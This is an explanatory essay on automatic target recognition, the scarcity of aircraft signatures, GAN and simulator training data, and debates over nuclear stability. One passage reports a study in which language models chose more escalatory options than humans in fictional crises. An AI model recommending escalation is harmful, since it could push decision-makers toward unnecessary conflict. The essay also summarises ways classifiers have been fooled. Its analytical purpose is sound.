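# Deep learning and synthetic training data in automatic target recognition, and the problem of telling military from civilian aircraft

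## How automatic target recognition works and what it needs to know

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that detects an object in sensor data and assigns it to a broad class, such as aircraft or truck, or a specific type, such as Tu-160 bomber or Boeing 737. The data may come from a radar, an infrared camera, an ordinary camera or a laser scanner. The idea is nearly as old as radar. Operators in the Second World War played the returning signal as sound and learned to tell bombers from fighters by ear. Computers later took over parts of the job, mainly because sensors began to collect far more data than people could look through.

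ATR software can recognise only what its developers can describe to it or show it, and examples of a foreign state's bombers or missile launchers are hard to get. Some writers on nuclear risk argue that deep learning could remove this long-standing limit, with generative adversarial networks (pairs of neural networks, one making images and the other trying to tell them from real ones) supplying the missing examples. Their concern is strategic stability, which *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020) defines as the absence of any incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up a nuclear force. Stability holds as long as each nuclear-armed state is confident that no adversary could undermine its deterrent, by nuclear or other means.

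### From raw data to a named type

Most of what a sensor records is not the target. *An Overview of Automatic Target Recognition* (Dudgeon and Lacoss, 1993) calls everything in a scene that is real but uninteresting, such as trees, buildings and parked cars, "clutter". It describes ATR as a pipeline that handles this excess of non-target data in stages. Simple, fast tests run over all the data and discard most of it. Slower, more specific tests then run only on what remains, so they cannot recover a target that the early tests discarded.

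In the 1990s, Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a system that followed these steps. *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) describes how a detector searched radar images of the ground for spots much brighter than their surroundings. The software cut out a small image, or chip, around each spot, measured the object's length, width and similar properties, looked for changes in the scene, and discarded whatever resembled clutter. A classifier then compared the remaining chips with stored examples of tanks, trucks and personnel carriers, and people made the final decision. With the system, two analysts and a supervisor could produce a target report within five minutes, a job that had taken seven analysts and a supervisor about half an hour.

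The last step can be more or less detailed. Telling an aircraft from a truck is coarse classification. Engineers often call the finer task of naming the type identification, although Dudgeon and Lacoss note that nobody uses these terms consistently. Telling bombers from airliners requires the finer level, since both are large aircraft with several engines.

### What each sensor records of an aircraft

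An object's signature is the pattern it produces in a given sensor, so an aircraft has a different signature for each kind of sensor.

An optical camera records reflected sunlight. An overhead photograph shows the features a person would look for, such as the sweep of the wings, the number of engines and the shadow of the tail. Optical cameras don't work in darkness or through cloud. An infrared camera records heat, which for an aircraft in flight comes mostly from the engines and exhaust. When the aircraft is on the ground, its infrared image depends on the weather and on whether the engines have run recently. Dudgeon and Lacoss give the example of a tank, which can appear brighter or darker than the ground around it depending on which is hotter.

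Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) supplies its own illumination and combines the echoes collected along the path of a moving aircraft or satellite into an image of the ground. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) calls its ability to work by day or night and in almost any weather a "game-changing advantage" in military operations, and credits it with a much longer range than infrared cameras or laser scanners. However, a radar gives away its own position when it transmits. A SAR image looks little like a photograph. Corners and flat plates reflect energy straight back to the radar and appear as bright points, other surfaces stay dark, and a grainy pattern called speckle covers the whole image. Even a small change in viewing angle can replace one set of bright points with another (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic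 Target Recognition*, 2025).

Inverse synthetic aperture radar (ISAR) gets its different viewpoints from the object's motion rather than the radar's, so it suits aircraft in flight.

Long-range surveillance radars often settle for less than an image. They produce a high-resolution range profile, which Brient, Velasco-Forero and Kassab (2026) describe in *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness*. The radar divides the line of sight into thin slices, or range cells, and adds up the strength of all the echoes within each:

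HRRP(r) = Σ σ(r, θ)

where σ is the echo strength at distance r and bearing θ, and the sum runs over the bearings that the beam covers. The result is a single jagged line, with peaks where some part of the object reflects strongly. Everything that lies at the same distance from the radar collapses into one number.

That compression has a cost. A 40-metre fuselage seen from straight ahead fills 40 metres of range, but from 60 degrees off the nose it fills only 20, because what counts is its length multiplied by the cosine of the angle. A long aircraft at one angle can therefore resemble a short one at another, and Brient and colleagues state the general point: different targets can give similar profiles under certain viewing conditions. Working with ships and army vehicles, they found that telling the classifier the viewing angle raised its accuracy by about 7% on average. A radar cannot measure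 that angle directly, but they could estimate it to within a few degrees from a ship's track. (Turning engine blades also modulate the echo, which gives some radars a further clue.)

### Templates, models and features

Template matching is the simplest of the traditional methods. Developers image each target from all sides, average images from neighbouring angles into templates, and store these with their labels. The software then compares the unknown chip with each template by computing the mean squared error, which is the squared difference in brightness averaged over all pixels. It chooses the target type with the smallest error, or returns "unknown" if even the best match is too poor. Novak and colleagues stored 72 templates for each vehicle, one for every five degrees of heading, so their library of ten vehicles held 720.

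Model-based recognition uses a description of the object instead of a set of stored images. The software forms a few hypotheses about the target's type, heading and distance, predicts what the sensor should record if each were true, and compares the predictions with the measurement part by part. This method doesn't require earlier measurements of the target from that particular angle, but it does require knowing the target's shape and materials well enough to compute a signature from them. For another country's newest bomber, getting that information may be no easier than getting the measurements.

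With hand-designed features, the developers choose numbers that they expect to differ between types, and a statistical classifier finds the boundaries between the types. The numbers can be as simple as length and width. Radar engineers can also approximate the whole echo as the sum of contributions from a few scattering centres, each with a position, a strength and an exponent for how its echo changes with frequency. The exponent indicates the kind of surface. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf give it as 1 for a corner formed by three plates, 0 for a sphere and −1 for diffraction at a corner. A few dozen such numbers can replace an image of thousands of pixels, but the method works poorly if the developers choose numbers that don't distinguish the types.

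### What a deep network does differently

With a deep network, developers don't have to guess which features will distinguish one target from another. The network consists of many layers of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes on a result. To train it, developers feed in labelled images, measure how far the output is from the correct label, and adjust all the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. If wing shape separates the labels in the training images, weights that respond to wing shape tend to emerge, even though nobody programmed the network to measure wings.

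A network can learn to tell aircraft classes apart by anything that separates them in the training images, including the background. If every bomber in the training set stands on the same kind of concrete, the network can identify bombers by the concrete. Zhou and colleagues give this as one reason networks lose accuracy when conditions change, since the correlations that worked within one dataset do not hold outside it.

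In *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)*, Chern, Groener and colleagues (2020) describe a system of this kind that the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin built to search satellite images. They trained it on 719 images of passenger and cargo aircraft and on 362 military aeroplanes that they picked out of 20 satellite images. It found 92% of the aircraft in its test, and 96% of its detections were correct. Both figures measure how well it found aircraft, not how well it sorted them into types.

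The human work has moved from designing features to labelling examples, which takes a lot of time. The Lockheed Martin team spent 404 hours labelling 12,214 gas wells for another task, finding wells in images, or about two minutes each. Official permits gave them the locations in North America. They found no records for Russia, so they looked through Siberian oil fields on Google Earth and labelled what appeared to be wells. Labelling military targets is similar but harder, because a label is an analyst's opinion when the owner publishes nothing.

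### Counting the errors

Engineers report a classifier's mistakes in a confusion matrix, which has a row for each true type and a column for each label the classifier gave. The one below condenses results from Novak and colleagues' template system. The first row covers two T-72 tanks, which were a known type but were not used in training. The second row covers a HMMWV and an M35 truck, which were not in the library, so the correct answer was "unknown".

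| True vehicle | Labelled T-72 | Labelled another target type | Labelled unknown | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-72 tanks | 463 | 0 | 43 | 506 |
| Vehicles not in the library | 0 | 61 | 438 | 499 |

The detection rate is the share of real targets that the system labels correctly, here 463 out of 506, or 91.5%. The false alarm rate is the share of irrelevant objects that receive a target's label, here 61 out of 499, or 12.2%. When the targets are military aircraft, the irrelevant objects are civilian aircraft. Accepting looser matches catches more targets but also raises more false alarms. Many deep-learning papers replace the false alarm rate with precision, the share of target labels that are correct, which depends on how common targets are as well as on the classifier.

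Of the 43 missed images, 39 showed a single T-72, which carried fuel drums on its rear that the training tank had lacked. The other T-72 lacked the training tank's side skirts, and the system missed it only four times. The developers could not have predicted from the method that the drums would matter about ten times as much as the skirts, and learned it by testing the actual vehicles.

### Why labelled signatures are scarce

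Dudgeon and Lacoss wrote in 1993 that developing an ATR system takes "an enormous quantity of data", and a count for a single aircraft type shows why. One image for every three degrees of heading makes 120 images. Repeating the circle at five elevation angles brings the total to 600. If the aircraft flies in four configurations, such as with and without external weapons or fuel tanks, the total is 2,400. Adding a second radar that works at another frequency doubles it to 4,800, without accounting for weather.

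Three degrees is a coarse step by the standards of radar research. *Teaching large language models to see in radar* (2025) uses simulated range profiles of 12 aircraft types at steps of 0.05 degrees, with 11 pitch angles and four polarisations (combinations of the orientations in which the radar sends and receives its waves). That makes 52,844 profiles for each type, covering only 60 degrees of heading. The full circle at the same spacing would take about 317,000. A classifier can probably manage with far fewer, since an aircraft's left side mirrors its right and neighbouring profiles are similar, but only tests on real aircraft can show how many fewer.

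Such numbers are easier to generate on a computer than to measure. *Progressive Multi-Level Alignments for Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation SAR Target Recognition* (2024) notes that real flight trials are expensive and slow, even when the aircraft's owner is willing to fly it in front of the radar. A foreign air force is not willing, and it decides when its bombers leave their shelters and which side they present, without announcing what they are carrying. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) gives this lack of cooperation as a reason for building a large dataset of ground vehicles instead of aircraft, whose types would have been hard to label and whose viewing angles would have been hard to control. That dataset has 194,324 images, while the two public SAR datasets that Zhou and colleagues list for classifying aircraft have 3,032 and 144. *MTSGL* (2025), a paper on recognising aircraft in SAR images, attributes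 the small size of such datasets to the cost of acquisition and to private ownership.

The public data are also lopsided toward civil airliners. SAR-AIRcraft-1.0, a standard set of satellite radar images, contains 16,463 aircraft. *Knowledge-Informed Neural Network for Complex-Valued SAR Image Recognition* (2025) lists its classes as six kinds of airliner, including the Airbus A330 and the Boeing 787, and one class called "other". For range profiles, *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming* (2025) used 5,661 measured profiles for each jamming setting, all from five types of civil airliner, while its profiles of the B-2, Tu-160, F-16 and F-22 were simulated.

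The imbalance arises because airliners fly on schedule past anyone's radar and broadcast who they are, which makes their data easy to label. Ships also broadcast their identities, and Brient and colleagues could draw on about 600,000 profiles of 93 vessels because each vessel's transponder had supplied its name. A bomber crew, however, can switch its transponder off. Armed forces do record the signatures of foreign aircraft but keep the results secret, so governments hold more data than the public collections contain, though outsiders cannot estimate how much more.

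### Parked aircraft and aircraft in flight

Nearly all public image collections show stationary aircraft on the ground from above, with the outline of the wings and fuselage visible to the sensor. The airfield also helps identify the aircraft, since one on a known bomber base is probably not an airliner. Analysts usually have time to check the result and can wait for another satellite pass. Zhou and colleagues limit their fifty-year survey to static SAR images and leave moving targets to separate reviews, explaining that the physics is different.

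A decision to fire at an aircraft depends on recognising it in flight. The radar observes it from far away and at a shallow angle, often nose-on as it approaches, and may produce only a range profile. The crew has minutes to decide, and usually relies on identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that a cooperating aircraft answers with a code. A correct answer identifies a friend, but an aircraft that does not answer could be an enemy, an airliner without the military equipment or a friend with a broken set. *Non-Cooperative Target Recognition (NCTR)*, a Canadian defence research document, presents recognition by radar signature as a way to fill that gap, and notes that military rules of engagement require positive identification before anyone may use a weapon. It envisages a library of synthetic signatures computed from digital models of each aircraft.

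Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the other. A network that identifies airliners on an apron has learned from their outlines seen from above, which a range profile does not contain.

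## Two views of what learned classifiers and generated data can do

The idea that generated images could make up for missing signatures entered the nuclear debate in a few sentences. The briefest version is in *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (2022) by James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen. Johnson writes that air and missile defences have used ATR since the 1970s, but that identification has progressed slowly because of "the limited database of target signatures". He writes that generative adversarial networks (GANs) "could alleviate this technical bottleneck" by generating realistic data to train and test the software, but he doesn't mention telling bombers from airliners.

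### Where the hopeful claim comes from

Johnson's passage closely follows one by Vincent Boulanin, who edited *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and wrote its chapter on the future of machine learning in nuclear weapon systems. Both writers discuss the 1970s, then the missing signatures, then GANs, and then suggest using drones as "decoys or flying mines".

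Boulanin discusses ATR as part of conventional air and missile defence. He says the difficulty lies in the library of target signatures. With older methods, designers have to load a large sample showing each target in "all conceivable variations of its operating environment", including different backgrounds and weather. He expects deep learning and GANs to simplify this. Deep learning would let a system learn for itself how types of target differ and how military objects differ from civilian ones, for example a strategic bomber from a commercial aeroplane. GANs would produce realistic synthetic data for training the system and testing it in simulation. He concludes that a system built this way "would perform comparatively much better" than one built with traditional methods.

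Boulanin offers little evidence. He cites one article for the claim about the bomber and the airliner, from the company magazine of Raytheon, which makes missiles and radars. He gives no experiment, figure or source for the claim of much better performance. He credits deep learning with separating bombers from airliners, and GANs only with supplying data, though a reader who takes the two sentences together may well conclude that GANs would help with the separation.

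In 2020 SIPRI published the longer report by Boulanin and several colleagues, which repeats the passage almost word for word and cites the same magazine. The new version lists more defensive functions that might improve, such as tracking and interception, but gives no new evidence about recognition. Elsewhere the report warns that machine-learning systems "can easily be fooled" and calls this a major weakness for target recognition. The three publications repeat one argument, so their agreement is not evidence that it is correct.

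Boulanin thinks machine learning is too immature to revolutionise nuclear strategy, and Johnson calls the algorithms of 2022 too unpredictable and brittle for unsupervised use where safety is critical. Both are more hopeful about easing the shortage of data.

Laboratories provide better support for that hope. DSIAC's *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, a summary from a US defence information centre, concludes that developers need computer simulation to get enough labelled radar images. *Fusion-based Target Recognition Systems*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), describes how the laboratory combines synthetic data, measurements of scale models and real data, and bases part of the recognition on computer-aided design models. Raeker (2023) found that good synthetic radar images could reduce the number of measured images needed by more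 than half at the same accuracy. These sources support the general idea of generating training data, but DSIAC and AFRL rely on simulation and design models, which bring in knowledge of shape and physics that a GAN on its own doesn't have.

### The case that the data will stay poor

Three years before James Johnson's article, Loss and Johnson (2019) argued in *Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?* that software cannot make up for poor data on nuclear forces. Rafael Loss worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, and the Johnson here is Joseph, a doctoral student in computer science. They were writing about mobile missile launchers, ground vehicles that an attacker would have to find and destroy before they fired, so only some of what they say applies to aircraft in flight.

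Loss and Johnson start with the training set. Photographs of commercial trucks are plentiful, while photographs of launchers are few and may not cover every model. Training on such a mixture rewards a network for missing launchers. For example, if 100 of 10,000 training images show launchers, a network that labels every image a truck is right 99% of the time. Adding synthetic launchers, such as warped copies of the real ones, would reduce the misses. But they expect it to raise false alarms as well, because trucks that resemble the warped launchers would be labeled launchers.

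Developers can correct the imbalance fairly easily. If they count each missed launcher as 99 errors during training, a network that always answers "truck" no longer scores well. But the weighting adds no information about what an unphotographed launcher looks like, which is the deeper problem. The prediction about false alarms depends on how good the synthetic images are. Warped copies are a crude kind, and Loss and Johnson don't discuss GANs or physics simulators, whose images might stay closer to real launchers and lead the network to mistake fewer trucks for them.

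They also doubt that images contain enough information. A vehicle's shape does not always reveal whether it carries a nuclear missile, and a flat picture records only part of the shape. Higher resolution and more viewing angles would help, but the network would then have many more features to sort through, which would take much more memory and computing time.

Loss and Johnson then argue from learning theory that a better algorithm could not compensate. An algorithm that learns every pattern in its training data also learns the chance ones, and may fail badly on new images. One that learns only the strongest patterns avoids this but does worse on individual images. No algorithm is best at every problem, and some error always remains. These limits apply to every learning problem, including the many that networks now handle well, so they do not show that an algorithm cannot recognize launchers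 in particular. Loss and Johnson also made the now outdated claim that AI could not learn rich concepts from a few examples or easily carry knowledge from one area to another.

Loss and Johnson's points about the opponent have held up better. A launcher's owner can hide it, change its design or plant misleading images in the attacker's training data. An attack on a nuclear force also happens only once, so developers can't learn from earlier attempts. Loss and Johnson cite the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's Scud launchers even though it controlled the air. They say the software must be nearly perfect, because the prospect of a single surviving warhead would make any leader hesitate. They think AI can reach that standard only in predictable surroundings.

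### A reply from the same magazine

Three weeks later, Zachary Kallenborn (2019) answered them in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*, also published in the online magazine *War on the Rocks*. He reduced their argument to "garbage in, garbage out" and granted most of its technical content, but objected that the software would not be working alone.

Intelligence services already watch nuclear forces and can train classifiers on the data they collect. Kallenborn cites a series of reported drone sightings over the naval base at Bangor, in Washington State, where eight Trident submarines are stationed. He doesn't claim to know who flew the drones, but an adversary could use such flights to gather images and other sensor data on the submarines. He admits that the public can hardly judge whether governments hold enough such data, because governments keep both the data and their collection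 methods secret.

Analysts can also check what the software reports against other imagery or send an aircraft for a closer look, and they can use what they know of an opponent's habits to narrow the search. If someone has just seen a submarine leave port, there is much less ocean to search. Kallenborn concludes that imperfect detection can still be dangerous, because an attacker would only need to know where the opposing forces were for a short period. He agrees with Loss and Johnson that AI is unlikely to threaten those forces from day to day.

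Boulanin and James Johnson believe signatures are scarce and expect data generated by GANs to relieve the shortage. If intelligence services collect as much as Kallenborn suspects, the shortage is smaller than it appears to outsiders, and GANs matter less. His trust in human checking also suits launchers better than aircraft in flight, which a crew has only minutes to check.

### Doubts from military pilots

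*Ready, Fire, Aim* (Browne, Harp and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the US Air Force's plans for about 1,000 "collaborative combat aircraft", uncrewed aircraft that would fight alongside piloted ones. Its four authors are Air Force officers who write from experience as test pilots. One of them, Byrnes, had already complained in *Nightfall* (2014) that hardly anyone was properly forecasting the future of uncrewed combat aircraft. *Ready, Fire, Aim* covers more than recognition, since such an aircraft must also decide what to do, but all three problems it describes affect ATR.

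Well-known demonstrations of AI air combat have not tested perception. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, a program beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight. Unlike the pilot, the program received the opponent's exact position, speed and direction throughout. When DARPA moved on to real flights with the X-62 test aircraft, the opposing aircraft transmitted a continuous feed of data about itself, which an enemy would not do. Browne and colleagues describe displays that show friends as enemies, or aircraft where there are none, and say that a good pilot notices when the picture can't be trusted. They go too far when they write of an "absence of research" on how image classifiers perform on military sensors, because engineers have published on radar recognition for decades, though much less on recognizing aircraft in flight.

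On data, the officers point out that American pilots' last two documented kills of crewed fighters date from 1999 and 2017, and that much of what the armed forces have recorded is secret, scattered or unlabelled. They reject synthetic data as a remedy for two reasons. The interactions between materials, radio waves, several sensors and the links between aircraft are very hard to model accurately. And a simulation "only incorporates known variables and interactions", so it leaves out whatever the enemy has kept hidden. Developers can generate more data by randomly varying the simulator's settings, but this doesn't add factors they haven't thought of. To show the effect unnoticed differences can have, the officers cite a breast-cancer detector whose accuracy fell from 93% to 70% when researchers moved it to another hospital, where lighting, photographic procedures and other factors differed.

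This is a stronger objection to learning tactics than to learning signatures. An enemy can change its tactics overnight, while an airframe stays much the same for decades (the American B-52 has been in service since the 1950s). However, new coatings, external weapons and jamming equipment change a signature.

The last problem is deliberate deception. Small stickers on a stop sign made a network label it a speed-limit sign with over 90% confidence. Researchers also added a faint pattern to radar images that made classifiers misidentify tanks and other vehicles up to 64% of the time, without knowing how the classifiers worked. This would be harder in the field, because the attacker would have to alter the radar echo itself or break into the data. But some deceptions need no expertise. US Marines got past a DARPA surveillance system by doing somersaults, carrying branches or walking inside a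 cardboard box.

Parts of Browne and colleagues' article are already out of date. They argue from the failure of self-driving cars and say that Waymo had yet to deploy fully autonomous vehicles, although it was already carrying paying passengers without a driver in several American cities. They also say that the most advanced algorithms can only "regurgitate training data in complex ways", which is no longer tenable. Uncrewed combat aircraft have also advanced. The Royal Australian Air Force reports that a semi-autonomous aircraft showed in a live-fire test that it could "detect, decide, and strike at range", and *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) describes supervising such aircraft in flight tests. A live-fire test shows that the steps from detection to firing can work together, but it is weak evidence about how well a system can classify unknown aircraft, because the organisers know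 which aircraft are in the air.

Browne and colleagues want the Air Force to keep these systems in development, and to buy only enough of them for experiments, until they have worked despite poor perception, realistic gaps in the data and an opponent who tries to fool them.

### What a generator can and cannot add

Much of this disagreement comes down to where new information about a target could come from. Of the two networks in a GAN, the generator G turns random numbers z into an image, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is real. Training pushes the two in opposite directions on the same quantity:

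min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real training image and E stands for an average. The sum is large when D gives real images a high probability of being real and generated ones a low probability. Training adjusts D to raise the sum and G to lower it. Ideally, the generated images end up varying in exactly the same way as the training images, and D can only guess which are real.

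A GAN's images are "realistic" if they resemble its training set. Boulanin himself describes the generator's task as "creating variations on images that it has already seen". If every available image of a bomber shows it parked, from above and in summer, an ideal GAN will produce more images of the same kind.

Information theory gives the general rule, known as the data processing inequality. Let T be the facts about how the target looks to a sensor, R the real images, and S the synthetic images that a generator makes from R and random numbers. Then

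I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Processing the real images can lose information about the target but cannot create any. If developers also supply outside knowledge K, such as the laws of reflection or a three-dimensional model, the limit rises to

I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R, K)

and the synthetic images can show things that no real image showed.

Suppose analysts have only overhead photographs of a new bomber. A GAN trained on them cannot produce the range profile that a radar would record from in front. But an engineer can measure the wings and fuselage in the photographs, build a three-dimensional model and calculate the profile from the physics of radar. The model will still be wrong wherever the engineer had to guess, perhaps about a radar-absorbing coating or the shape of the ducts that lead to the engines.

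GANs can still be useful despite the inequality, because networks rarely extract all the information in their training images. Generated variations can help them extract more, for instance by making individual pictures harder to memorise. A generator trained on many aircraft types can also learn from the well-photographed ones how weather, background and sensor noise alter an image, then apply those changes to a rarely photographed bomber. This should work for snow on a runway, but it is riskier for the aircraft's own radar echo, which depends on that aircraft's shape.

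Simulators also have limits, as Martin Hagström, a military engineer, pointed out in the volume Boulanin edited. He considers target recognition a suitable job for machine learning because nobody can write down a concise formula for what a target looks like. But where measurements are scarce, he writes, data simulated with a model "will be limited by the scope of that model". He thinks machine learning may not be a solution for problems with little data unless the application can tolerate that limit.

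### Where the two sides part

The doubting view can be set out as an argument:

1. A classifier is reliable only in conditions that its training data represent.
2. Real examples of another state's nuclear forces are few and leave out many conditions.
3. A generator trained only on those examples cannot supply the missing conditions.
4. Outside knowledge is not complete or accurate enough to supply them either.
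5. Therefore generated data cannot remove the shortage.

Nobody in this debate disputes that training data must represent the conditions of use. Boulanin writes that machine-learning systems are "only as good as the data on which they are trained". Kallenborn says real examples need not be scarce, at least for a state with good intelligence services.

Boulanin and James Johnson accept that examples are few, so they must believe either that a generator can create the missing information by itself or that outside knowledge can provide it, though they don't say which. It is mathematically wrong that a generator can do this by itself. The view that outside knowledge can provide the information is defensible, and the engineers at AFRL work on that basis, but it makes the simulator and the three-dimensional model more important than the GAN. Loss and Johnson concede that outside knowledge helps,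 writing that "intimate knowledge of the object to be detected" raises accuracy, but they doubt that an attacker could obtain such knowledge about nuclear forces. Browne and colleagues deny most firmly that outside knowledge is enough, because the people who build a simulation can include only what they know.

What remains is a set of factual questions:

- How many measured signatures of foreign aircraft do governments hold, and from which angles?
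- How much accuracy does a classifier lose when developers train it on synthetic data and test it on measured data? A small loss for aircraft would count heavily against Browne and colleagues.
- How closely can engineers model a foreign bomber without access to it, including its coatings and engine ducts?
- How different do bombers and airliners look to a given sensor? If the difference is large, a rough model may be enough to separate them, even if the same methods fail on launchers that resemble trucks.
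- How quickly can an owner alter or disguise a signature, and how quickly can developers on the other side notice and retrain?
- How many errors can the user afford? Loss and Johnson demand near-perfection because they have a disarming nuclear strike in mind, while Kallenborn assumes that analysts will catch some of the mistakes. For a crew deciding whether to fire at an aircraft, a single false alarm could destroy an airliner.

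## Three views of what this means between nuclear powers

If developers overcame the shortage of signatures and two nuclear-armed rivals could both identify aircraft faster and more accurately than they do now, some writers on nuclear strategy would expect fewer dangerous mistakes in a crisis. Others would expect new reasons to strike first, and a few think the aircraft's owner could cancel out most of the advantage. These writers discuss missile warning, software that advises commanders and the search for mobile launchers. Hardly any discuss bombers and airliners directly, so their arguments need some adjustment to apply to aircraft.

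### Fewer mistakes and more time

A government that believes it is under nuclear attack has very little time to decide how to respond. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, consider a Russian missile attack on the American missile base at Minot, North Dakota. American doctrine requires both satellites and radar to detect the attack before the president may launch the threatened missiles. With an ordinary warhead, the president has about 14 minutes to decide after radar confirms the attack. A hypersonic glide vehicle flies lower, so radar detects it later, leaving the president two minutes.

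Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an article for the London research institute Chatham House, argues that AI could help because it recognises patterns faster than a person and can take in more of the data, which would give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that the extra time would favour deliberate thinking over snap judgement. Johnson (2020), in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, reaches a much darker conclusion but grants that automation could reduce false warnings caused by human error.

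The same reasoning applies to an unidentified aircraft that approaches a border during a crisis. A good classifier makes the air-defence crew less likely to mistake an airliner for a bomber. It also produces a result sooner, which gives the crew time to radio the aircraft, measure it again or ask a superior. As a result, crews fire on fewer airliners and send fewer false reports of bombers to the national leadership.

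The hopeful argument depends on people using the time saved by quicker identification to check the result. The software can't make them do so, and armed forces want AI partly to act before an opponent can respond. If crews in exercises used the saved time simply to fire sooner, that would count heavily against the argument.

A correct label can also cause alarm. Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025) point out in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a SIPRI paper, that the United States uses nuclear-capable stealth bombers for conventional attacks on ships. An aircraft's type therefore doesn't reveal what it is carrying or what orders its crew has. An operator who would once have reported an unknown aircraft might now correctly report a nuclear-capable bomber and frighten the government more.

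Messmer also has doubts, because there is little data from nuclear crises and a system trained on other crises could miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one. The lack of data matters more for recognizing an aircraft by its behavior than by its shape, which stays the same in a crisis. Crews may switch off transponders, jam radars and fly unusual routes, and a classifier's peacetime training data may include none of this.

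The SIPRI volumes of 2019 and 2020 support the technical half of the hopeful argument, since Boulanin expects better recognition to improve air and missile defence, but they don't treat the result as simply stabilising. The 2019 volume also considers why machine learning might become the focus of an arms race, and in 2020 Boulanin and colleagues proposed that nuclear-armed states agree on concrete limits to AI in their nuclear forces.

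### Trust in a label nobody can check

Johnson concludes that AI that replaces human judgement in strategic decisions will be "fundamentally destabilizing". He thinks commanders are unlikely to knowingly hand control of nuclear weapons to a machine. He worries instead about software that is officially meant only to support people.

As such software proves reliable, its users trust it more and cross-check it less, a tendency known as automation bias. They may accept its answer even when other evidence contradicts it. Johnson doubts that leaving the final decision to a person solves the problem, because people tend to put in less effort when they share a task with a machine, much as they do with colleagues. A tactical tool can then shape a strategic decision, as when a wrong label on a radar screen leads to a report of an incoming bomber and the leaders who receive the report can't see how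 it arose.

Chernavskikh and Palayer identify the same source of danger. They distinguish systems that describe a situation, systems that predict what will happen and systems that recommend an action. ATR only describes, but they think the way a system presents information can be enough to push a commander toward escalation. The experimental evidence they cite is a study in which language models often chose more escalatory options than human participants in fictional crises, which is weak evidence about a classifier that only names aircraft.

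They expect the risk to be greatest for states that can launch missiles within minutes of a warning, such as the United States and Russia. China and India typically store warheads separately from their launchers in peacetime, which would give them more time to discover a mistake.

Governments may also tune the same software differently. According to Johnson, Chinese planners worry most about missing a real nuclear attack, while Americans generally worry more about false alarms. A country that mainly fears missed attacks could therefore use all of a better classifier's improvement to catch more bombers, and have as many false alarms as before. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (2025), using Russia as its example, argues more broadly that nuclear powers with different understandings of deterrence could misread each other more often once AI influences their decisions.

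Johnson's 2020 article complicates the hopes he expressed in 2022 for training data made by GANs. In it he wrote that a machine-learning system for nuclear early warning would have to learn almost entirely from simulated data, which he called "extremely risky". The two views are compatible, because radar can sometimes measure foreign bombers in flight, whereas nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear attack. But the article also presents GANs as a means of deception. Johnson imagines a third party leaking false satellite images of one state's missile launchers on the move, which its rival takes for preparations to attack. A GAN good enough to make convincing training images of a bomber could also make convincing fakes to mislead an adversary.

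The argument about trust holds only if people accept wrong labels that they would have questioned without the software. If crews in realistic exercises overruled the classifier's mistakes as reliably as they caught their own, that would be evidence against it. Johnson mentions that people trained to recognise automation bias made fewer errors of certain kinds, which is encouraging.

### The hunt for retaliatory forces

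A separate danger arises when an attacker uses the software to find targets. Nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that would survive a first strike and could be used to retaliate. Some would survive because they are well protected, others because the attacker doesn't know where they are. Chernavskikh and Palayer argue that AI could help an attacker locate these weapons and strike them with conventional ones. In a crisis, the country that owns them would then feel pressure to use its nuclear weapons before losing them, and the attacker might become bolder. This could happen even if the software works poorly, as long as both governments believe it works well.

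Automatic recognition helps an attacker little while bombers are at their main bases, because the locations of those bases are public. It helps more once an air force disperses the bombers to other airfields, which Fetter and Sankaran say might happen in a crisis. The attacker would then have to search images of many airfields, some of which may also hold civilian aircraft, to find a few bombers before they moved again.

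In an earlier SIPRI paper, *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, Chernavskikh (2024) reports that the American agency that analyses satellite imagery plans a large five-year investment in data labelling, which is groundwork for automatic target recognition. He expects machine learning to help find missile silos, aircraft and mobile launchers, though he lists unreliable output and a lack of good data among the obstacles.

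Chernavskikh and Palayer still expect large, varied arsenals to remain relatively secure in the near term, because an attacker would have to destroy submarines, silos and airbases together to disarm a large nuclear power. Smaller arsenals, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. The two also think concern about advanced American conventional weapons is probably one cause of China's nuclear build-up. They connect drone incursions during the war in Ukraine with Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine, which explicitly includes uncrewed aircraft among the aerospace attacks that could justify nuclear use.

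The weak point in this argument is the assumption that the attacker lacks recognition. A better classifier changes little if the attacker can already recognise the bombers but has no weapon that arrives in time. The claim about escalation would also be weaker if governments learned that a rival could track their dispersed bombers and still left their own alert levels and arsenals unchanged. China's build-up provides some support for the claim, but it may have several causes.

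### What the owner can do in response

Fetter and Sankaran study the same hunt and give more weight to the defender's options. The attacker has to see its targets almost continuously, identify them despite attempts at deception, and reach them before they move. The defender only has to prevent one of these steps.

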